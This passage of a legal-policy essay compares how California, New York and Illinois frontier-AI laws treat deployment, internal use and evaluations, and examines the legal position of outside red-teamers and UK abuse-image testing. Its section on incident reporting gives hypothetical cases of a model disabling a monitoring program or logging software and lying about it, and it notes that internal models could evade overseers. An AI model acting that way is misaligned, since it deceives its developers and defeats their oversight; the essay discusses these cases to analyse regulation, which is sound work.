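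The word "primary" makes this exception looser than the EU AI Act's exclusion for systems with the "sole purpose" of scientific research. A developer can have a second reason for giving someone access, such as winning a customer. Suppose a bank tests an unreleased model for a month to see whether it can detect fraud. The bank is evaluating the model, but the developer's main aim may be to sell it. SB 53 does not specify whose purpose counts. It seems better to use the developer's purpose, because the developer decides who gets access and is responsible for the report.

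SB 53 doesn't define "third party" either. A company's own staff are presumably not third parties, but contractors might be. This could matter for contractors who use an unreleased model for ordinary office work, but it makes little difference for those who test the model, since the exception covers them anyway.

### What applies before deployment

Several duties under SB 53 apply whether or not a model is deployed. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased models, the decision to use a model "extensively internally", and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer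 sets another reasonable schedule.

SB 53 covers a model that never leaves the company, but the public learns much less about it than about a released model. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explains that amendments removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements. The state now receives summaries of these assessments in confidence, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. People can read a company's general account of how it handles internal risk, but not what it found when it assessed a particular internal model.

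One reason for secrecy is that a summary could alert attackers to a weakness the company hasn't fixed. But outsiders can't judge the quality of a company's assessments without seeing them. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have imposed duties sooner. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have required developers to have safety protocols and a means of shutting a model down before they began training it. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

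### Deception inside an evaluation

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
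- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.

The fourth kind is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This can occur before anyone is hurt. It counts only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

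A drafter would have good reason to want that exclusion. Evaluators might give a model a task, let it discover that a monitoring program is blocking it, and record whether it disables the program and lies about it. If the model does both, the evaluators have the information they were looking for. If they had to report each such result as an incident, a company that ran hundreds of demanding tests would look more dangerous than one that ran none. State officials would also have to separate real emergencies from staged ones.

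The exclusion does not cover everything a company calls an evaluation. Suppose a team is measuring how well a model writes code, and the model switches off the logging software and hides that it did so. Nobody designed the test to provoke this, so the behaviour could be a reportable incident if it shows a large enough increase in risk. The same is true of deception during ordinary training. A written test plan would be better evidence of what the test was designed to provoke than the test's name, particularly if the team wrote the plan before the model misbehaved.

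The drawback is that a test designed to provoke deception may give the first sign that a model is dangerous. A large developer should take such a result into account in its risk assessments, and some of it may then reach the state in a quarterly summary. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less does not have to send those summaries or publish assessment results, so it would not have to tell the state even if its model repeatedly deceived evaluators in such tests.

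### New York and Illinois

New York at first defined deployment more broadly. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the governor signed in December 2025 counted a developer's own use of a frontier model as deployment. The text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), exempted use for training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, or complying with the law. A company whose staff used a new model to write office software would have deployed it. The company would have had to publish a safety protocol first, and the act would have barred the use if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

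Legislators soon replaced that definition. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the act on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment's Assembly companion, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definitions of "deploy", including the exception, and of a critical safety incident.

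Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The exception in the final text, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also covers access for "researching" the model. This may help a university that wants to study how a model works before its release, but it should not help a chemist who uses the same model to study proteins, because that research is not about the model. A separate Illinois House bill would have counted a developer's own use as deployment, as New York's first version did.

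| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access that isn't deployment | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Same as California | Mainly for researching, developing or evaluating the model |
| Staff use | Not deployment | Not deployment | Not deployment |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it occurred |
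| Statement on file before developing a model in the state | Not required | Required of large developers | Required of large developers from 2027 |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028, for large developers |

In New York and Illinois, a large developer needs a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company's owners and offices rather than its risks. Because the requirement covers all three activities, a developer can't avoid it by calling a release an evaluation. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research. A company can't get this exemption by calling its work research, because only those institutions qualify.

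The audits may affect oversight more than any difference in definitions. Illinois is the first state to require them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor will check whether a large developer has complied with its duties, including those on internal use, and can see the unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. This will be the first time the law requires an outsider to check what a company says about a model that only its staff use.

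### Google's "experimental" release

Before these laws, the main commitments to publish safety information were voluntary. In 2023 Google and other companies promised the White House they would publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than the existing state of the art. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they also promised to publicly report their models' capabilities and explain how they assessed risks. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes these pledges and Google's apparent failure to keep them.

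Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its safety tests. TIME reports that on 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, explained the missing card by saying that the release was "experimental", though Google had already tested the model for safety. She said the company wanted to offer the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and would publish a model card when it launched the production version.

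Yet days before Doshi's explanation, Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. It said it wanted to get its most intelligent model into more people's hands "asap".

Google published a short card, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), on 16 April, 22 days after the release. By then the model's label had changed to "preview". In the card, Google promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. On 28 April it added 17 pages on specific evaluations, which found "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

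In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They argued that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" did not release Google from its safety obligations. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that they asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. But Google told TIME that it had shared this model with the institute only after releasing it in March.

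Doshi's argument is reasonable for a small trial, because a company may not want to publish a long report on a version it expects to replace within a month. The argument is much weaker for a model that hundreds of millions of people can use, because they face the risks of the current version. If Google had finished its safety tests before the release, it could have published a summary of them the same day.

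If SB 53 had been in force and Gemini 2.5 Pro had exceeded its compute threshold, Google would probably have had to publish a transparency report no later than when it made the model available to all free users. The law makes no exception for experimental releases or previews. Google could have argued that the release was primarily meant to develop the model with users' feedback, but its announcement suggested that the purpose was to let people use it. A short report might have been enough, because SB 53 requires only summaries.

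OpenAI relied on a different label that spring when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It said the model was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. That meaning of "frontier" depends on what else a company sells. Under the state laws, a model above the threshold is a frontier model even if the same company has a better one.

### Review stages inside OpenAI

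Companies can set their own triggers for oversight earlier than the law does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before it is released to the public. The table compares OpenAI's main controls with a large developer's duties in California.

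| Stage | OpenAI's main controls | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Keep the model in an isolated computing environment | Follow the published framework; report critical incidents |
| Use by staff | Test its alignment and monitor it closely | The same, plus confidential summaries of internal risk assessments |
| Release | Protect against misuse and misalignment at scale | The same, plus a public transparency report |

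OpenAI uses "deployment" for both the second and third stages, but California's SB 53 uses it only for the third. An employee who says that a model has been "deployed internally" is therefore following OpenAI's usage but not SB 53's.

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after an incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use where a model has access to tools. A rule triggered by release would have applied too late, because the danger arose during development.

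OpenAI had accepted part of this argument earlier. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a requirement triggered by training itself, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

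These are OpenAI's own rules, and its leaders can approve or reject what its internal safety group recommends. Whether a state could enforce them depends partly on which document they are in, because SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking the frontier framework it publishes under the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its risk assessments for SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If the new review stages appear only outside the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI could probably drop them without breaching its duty to follow that framework, although it would still be barred from misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

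### Keeping models inside the company

A company might never let anyone but its staff use its strongest model, either because it judges the model too dangerous to release or because it prefers to keep it for its own work.

If a company keeps a model internal, criminals can't use it unless they steal it, and the company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than a few hundred million customers. But an internal model could still do a great deal of damage if it evades its overseers, because staff may give it access to valuable code, computers and other models. The company would also benefit from its most powerful system while everyone else had to guess what it could do.

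All three state laws would treat such a model as undeployed, no matter how many employees used it or for how long. The company would never have to issue a transparency report on it. The company might even sell the model's work, such as software or a scientific analysis, without deploying the model, since the customer would receive only the result. New York's first definition would have covered much of this use, but the parliamentarians' definition would not, because a model that only staff can use is not publicly accessible.

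Companies are unlikely to keep models internal simply to avoid a transparency report, which costs little compared with what a release can earn. But if developers held back the models they considered most dangerous, the public would get the least information about those models. Legislators could require a public summary once a company uses a model extensively, whether or not it releases the model. This trigger could borrow the phrase "use it extensively internally" from SB 53, though someone would have to define "extensively".

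### Self-driving cars and research-only tests

Regulators in other fields have had to decide whether to accept a company's description of an unfinished product. On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in Volvos that it advertised as self-driving. Uber did not have the permit that California required for testing autonomous vehicles on public roads. It argued that it did not need one because its cars could not drive without a person supervising them and were therefore no more autonomous than cars with advanced driver assistance.

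The argument had some support in state law, which defined autonomous technology as technology capable of driving a vehicle without a person's active physical control or monitoring. But the state's rules for testing such vehicles required a trained person behind the wheel, ready to take over. If having that person there meant a car was not autonomous, hardly any test car would have needed a permit.

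On the first day, the Department of Motor Vehicles told Uber to stop. Uber refused, and a week later the department revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber moved them to Arizona, which didn't require a permit, and obtained a Californian permit the following March. The department succeeded because the law defined the vehicles by what their technology could do, and because it controlled whether Uber's cars could be on the road, but it could not stop Uber from taking them to a state with weaker rules.

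The FDA has had a similar problem with diagnostic products. A manufacturer can sell a test that is still in the laboratory research phase without meeting most of the requirements for medical devices if the label reads "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." Some laboratories used such products to diagnose patients anyway, and some manufacturers encouraged this.

In guidance published in November 2013, the FDA said it determines what a product is for from all the circumstances of its distribution, not just its label. These include how the manufacturer advertises the product and whether it helps laboratories validate the product for use on patients. If these contradict the label, the FDA can treat the product as an illegally sold diagnostic device. A 2011 draft had also told manufacturers not to sell to laboratories that they knew were using the products for diagnosis.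 The final version dropped this, so a customer's misuse does not by itself change the manufacturer's purpose.

The FDA's approach suits the phrase "primary purpose" in the state AI laws better than California's approach to Uber, which depended on what the car was capable of. The same AI model can be available for evaluation or for ordinary use, so a regulator has to infer the purpose from what the company does, such as whom it invites, what it charges, what it tells users and what it does with their feedback.

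### A large preview in the example case

Suppose the example company is a large developer and its model is above the compute threshold. The company offers the warmer version to five million users as a "preview" for three months. It states in a notice that the preview is for evaluation only, and it includes a feedback button with each answer.

The company has almost certainly deployed the model in all three states. Paying subscribers can use it for anything they would use the ordinary chatbot for, and few of them are trying to evaluate it. The company could find out whether people like the new personality with fewer than five million users. If its advertisements invite people to "meet your new companion", they are better evidence of the company's purpose than the notice is.

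The original two-week comparison is a harder case. The company needed large groups to detect rare signs of distress, and it set an end date and measures in advance. So it has a fair argument that its primary purpose is to evaluate the model, even though the users just want answers. If a regulator accepted this, the company could postpone its transparency report until it released the warmer version to everyone. The argument would be much weaker if the company left the warmer version running after the two weeks because people liked it.

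Even if both activities are deployment, the company must produce a new report only if the warmer version counts as new or substantially modified under its own framework. In that report, the company must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident of certain listed kinds causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It wouldn't have to mention loneliness, psychosis or emotional dependence, so a user would not learn from the report whether the warmer chatbot had distressed anyone during the preview.

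## Red-teaming and permission to test

A transparency report doesn't have to mention emotional harm, so an outsider who wants to know whether the warmer chatbot distresses people may have to provoke distressing behaviour from it directly. The company's terms of use may forbid that. A tester who calls this "red-teaming" is usually claiming permission to do something that would otherwise break a rule, whereas a company that calls an experiment a product test may be trying to avoid review.

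### What the word means

In computer security, a red team is a group authorised to imitate an attack on an organisation's systems. Without that authorisation, the same act is an attack. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI researchers borrowed the term to describe a search for a wider range of flaws. Their paper applies it to outsiders who test released systems, with or without the developer's consent. A tester without permission can therefore use a term that implies permission in computer security.

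President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". The flaws included harmful or discriminatory output as well as security holes. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but 2024 guidance on generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, describes the practice in similar terms. The EU AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out "adversarial testing" as part of evaluating them, but this requirement gives outsiders no right to test the models.

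Red-teaming is a form of evaluation that tests whether a chatbot can be made to give a dangerous answer, while other evaluations can measure how often it gives one. Security researchers traditionally look for flaws that let someone break into a system or read other people's data. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions may have no such flaw, so someone who studies it may not qualify for the legal protections that security researchers have won.

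### Rules an outside tester may break

The main US law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Many violations are also crimes. Longpre and colleagues think a developer could use the law against a researcher who uses a model in an unintended way, though they call the legal analysis complex. A tester who only sends messages through an ordinary account has a good defence, because in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court limited "exceeding" access to reaching parts of a computer that are off limits to the user.

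Under Justice Department policy since 2022, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, the tester must try to avoid harm and use the findings primarily to promote security or safety. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. Longpre and colleagues write that OpenAI tried to have a New York Times lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into OpenAI's model amounted to hacking.

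Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A violation can lead to a civil suit, or to prosecution if it is wilful and for profit.

Terms of service are the easiest rules to break. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included getting past a model's safeguards. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would prohibit independent research on breaching safeguards, "red-teaming or not". Other terms affect psychologists more than security researchers. For example, Anthropic restricted the use of its models to infer people's emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

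A company can enforce its terms by closing an account, without going to court. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Replacing suspended accounts can cost hundreds of dollars.

### The copyright decision

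Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201. Security researchers already had one, and in the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for another to cover research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, this included research on biased or sexually explicit output and on output that infringes copyright. NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency that the Office must consult, supported enabling such research. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, refused the exemption on the Office's advice.

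One reason was a lack of evidence. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) explains in the final rule that its head recommends an exemption only if a "preponderance of the evidence" supports it. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* reports that the evidence did not show section 1201 significantly deterred testing. In a letter to the Office, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) had cited the many signatories of an open letter as a sign that legal uncertainty discouraged research. But signatures don't show which law people fear, and there is usually little evidence of studies that researchers decided not to start.

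The other reason was that the problems came from companies' control of their online platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption would have let researchers circumvent a lock, but not restored a closed account or waived a company's terms. An official at the Office told IPWatchdog (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024) that the refusal concerned the scope of the law and was not a judgement on the research.

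The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that the Office also said common AI research techniques do not, by themselves, violate section 1201. Testers can now cite that view, but a court could disagree, and terms of service remain the larger obstacle.

### The proposed safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues want developers to remove that obstacle voluntarily by making two promises. In a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research under its published rules, and to waive any terms that would prohibit the work. In a technical safe harbour, it promises to try not to penalise researchers' accounts, to reinstate any it suspends by mistake, and to offer a transparent appeal.

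In return, researchers report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. They must not disrupt the service or deliberately access other people's data. If they come across such data, they have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

Some companies had safe harbours in 2024, but these mainly covered traditional security flaws. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. A safe harbour on those terms gives little protection to someone whose findings embarrass the company. Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities or non-profits approve researchers' access and take responsibility for misuse by the people they approve. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.

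The protection depends on what people do, which someone can check afterwards, so criminals can't get it just by claiming to be researchers. This works for lawsuits, since a company can investigate before it sues. It is harder to apply to account suspensions, because a company may have to suspend someone seeking dangerous information before it knows why they want it.

After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. OpenAI later invited four organisations to work on site. They have much deeper access than a public account gives, but only because OpenAI chose them. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to companies' terms, which would permit genuine research with appropriate ethical oversight. Under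 such terms, a researcher might want an ethics committee's approval even where no law requires it, because it would help them get the company's permission.

### Testing for child sexual abuse material

A company's promise cannot protect testers from criminal law. In the UK, creating or possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime, even if they are AI-generated, so testers who produce one while checking a model's safeguards could face prosecution. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, acknowledged this risk in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Most companies have therefore relied on indirect and imperfect tests, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

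In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised testers check AI models directly. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. According to the foundation, reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025.

The proposal became law in April 2026 as sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June. The sections allow ministers to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences. Parliament must approve the regulations, and ministers must then authorise particular testers. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations yet, so a developer that generated an illegal image to test its model would still risk prosecution.

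The defence will cover work to find out whether a technology can create prohibited material or whether someone has adapted it to do so. Prohibited material also includes extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, change or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. The regulations can also make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine.

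The detailed safeguards are still to come. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) argues that ministers must be able to update them as the technology changes. It also explains that Parliament will not vote on individual authorisations. Without a vote, new testers can be approved more quickly, but ministers are left free to choose which organisations may test.

The Act permits testing but doesn't require it, so it may give a careful developer a defence it needs without making a careless one test. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

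### Purpose, identity or procedure

The law can base permission to test on why someone is testing, who they are or how they test, and each basis has its own weaknesses.

| Basis | Example | Who could abuse it | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | US policy on good-faith security research | Someone who plans misuse and calls it research | People with mixed motives, or without the money to prove good ones |
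| Identity | Authorised testers in the UK | An official or company that approves only friendly testers; a dishonest employee of an approved tester | Critics, freelancers and small charities |
| Procedure | The safe harbour of Longpre and colleagues | A developer that writes rules to delay bad news; a patient attacker who follows them | People who can't follow complicated rules, or who need to publish immediately |

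Permission based on purpose is the most open kind, but it leaves testers unsure of their position until someone challenges them. For example, the 2026 Act creates an offence, not yet in force, of possessing AI models adapted to create abuse images, with a defence for people who acted to prevent or investigate crime. They will have to prove their purpose after prosecutors have charged them, and few researchers would take that risk.

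Permission based on who the testers are gives them certainty but makes them dependent on whoever grants it. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, October 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had stopped asking American developers not to share unreleased models with the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's access had depended on a foreign government's policy, though its expertise had not changed.

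Permission for most chatbot testing should depend on whether the tester follows set procedures. A cruel or dangerous answer in a tester's own account usually harms nobody else, and others can check later whether the tester followed the rules. The rules should set a date after which researchers may publish, and someone other than the developer should decide disputes about whether a tester acted in good faith.

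Testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material needs stricter control, because making an image can itself do harm, particularly if it shows a real child. Checking the tester's conduct afterwards would be too late. The UK was right to base permission on a limited purpose, named testers and conditions on how they work. However, few independent researchers will be able to check the approved testers' results.

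### The contractors and the academic

The contractors in the example case have the company's permission to test. The company can authorise them to use its systems and waive its own terms, so they face little risk under computer-misuse law or section 1201 if they keep to the agreed work. However, if the company built its chatbot on another developer's model, that developer's terms may still prohibit the testing. And if the chatbot can make pictures, the company cannot authorise a contractor in the UK to test whether it will produce abuse images.

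Suppose an academic opens an ordinary account and has the same conversations as the contractors, to see whether the warmer version encourages delusions. She probably breaks no computer-misuse law by typing messages, and the Copyright Office's clarification makes a claim under section 1201 less likely. But she may be breaching the company's terms, and the company can close her account. Approval from her university's ethics committee would not change that, just as the Zurich committee's review did not give its researchers Reddit's permission.

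A safe harbour would help the tester only if it covered emotional harm as well as security flaws. She would also need to know which version she was testing. During the two-week comparison, her account might get the old chatbot, and the company could change either version before she finished. Longpre and colleagues note that researchers often need continued access to a fixed version of a model. Permission to test through a public account would not give her that access, so the company would have to provide it.
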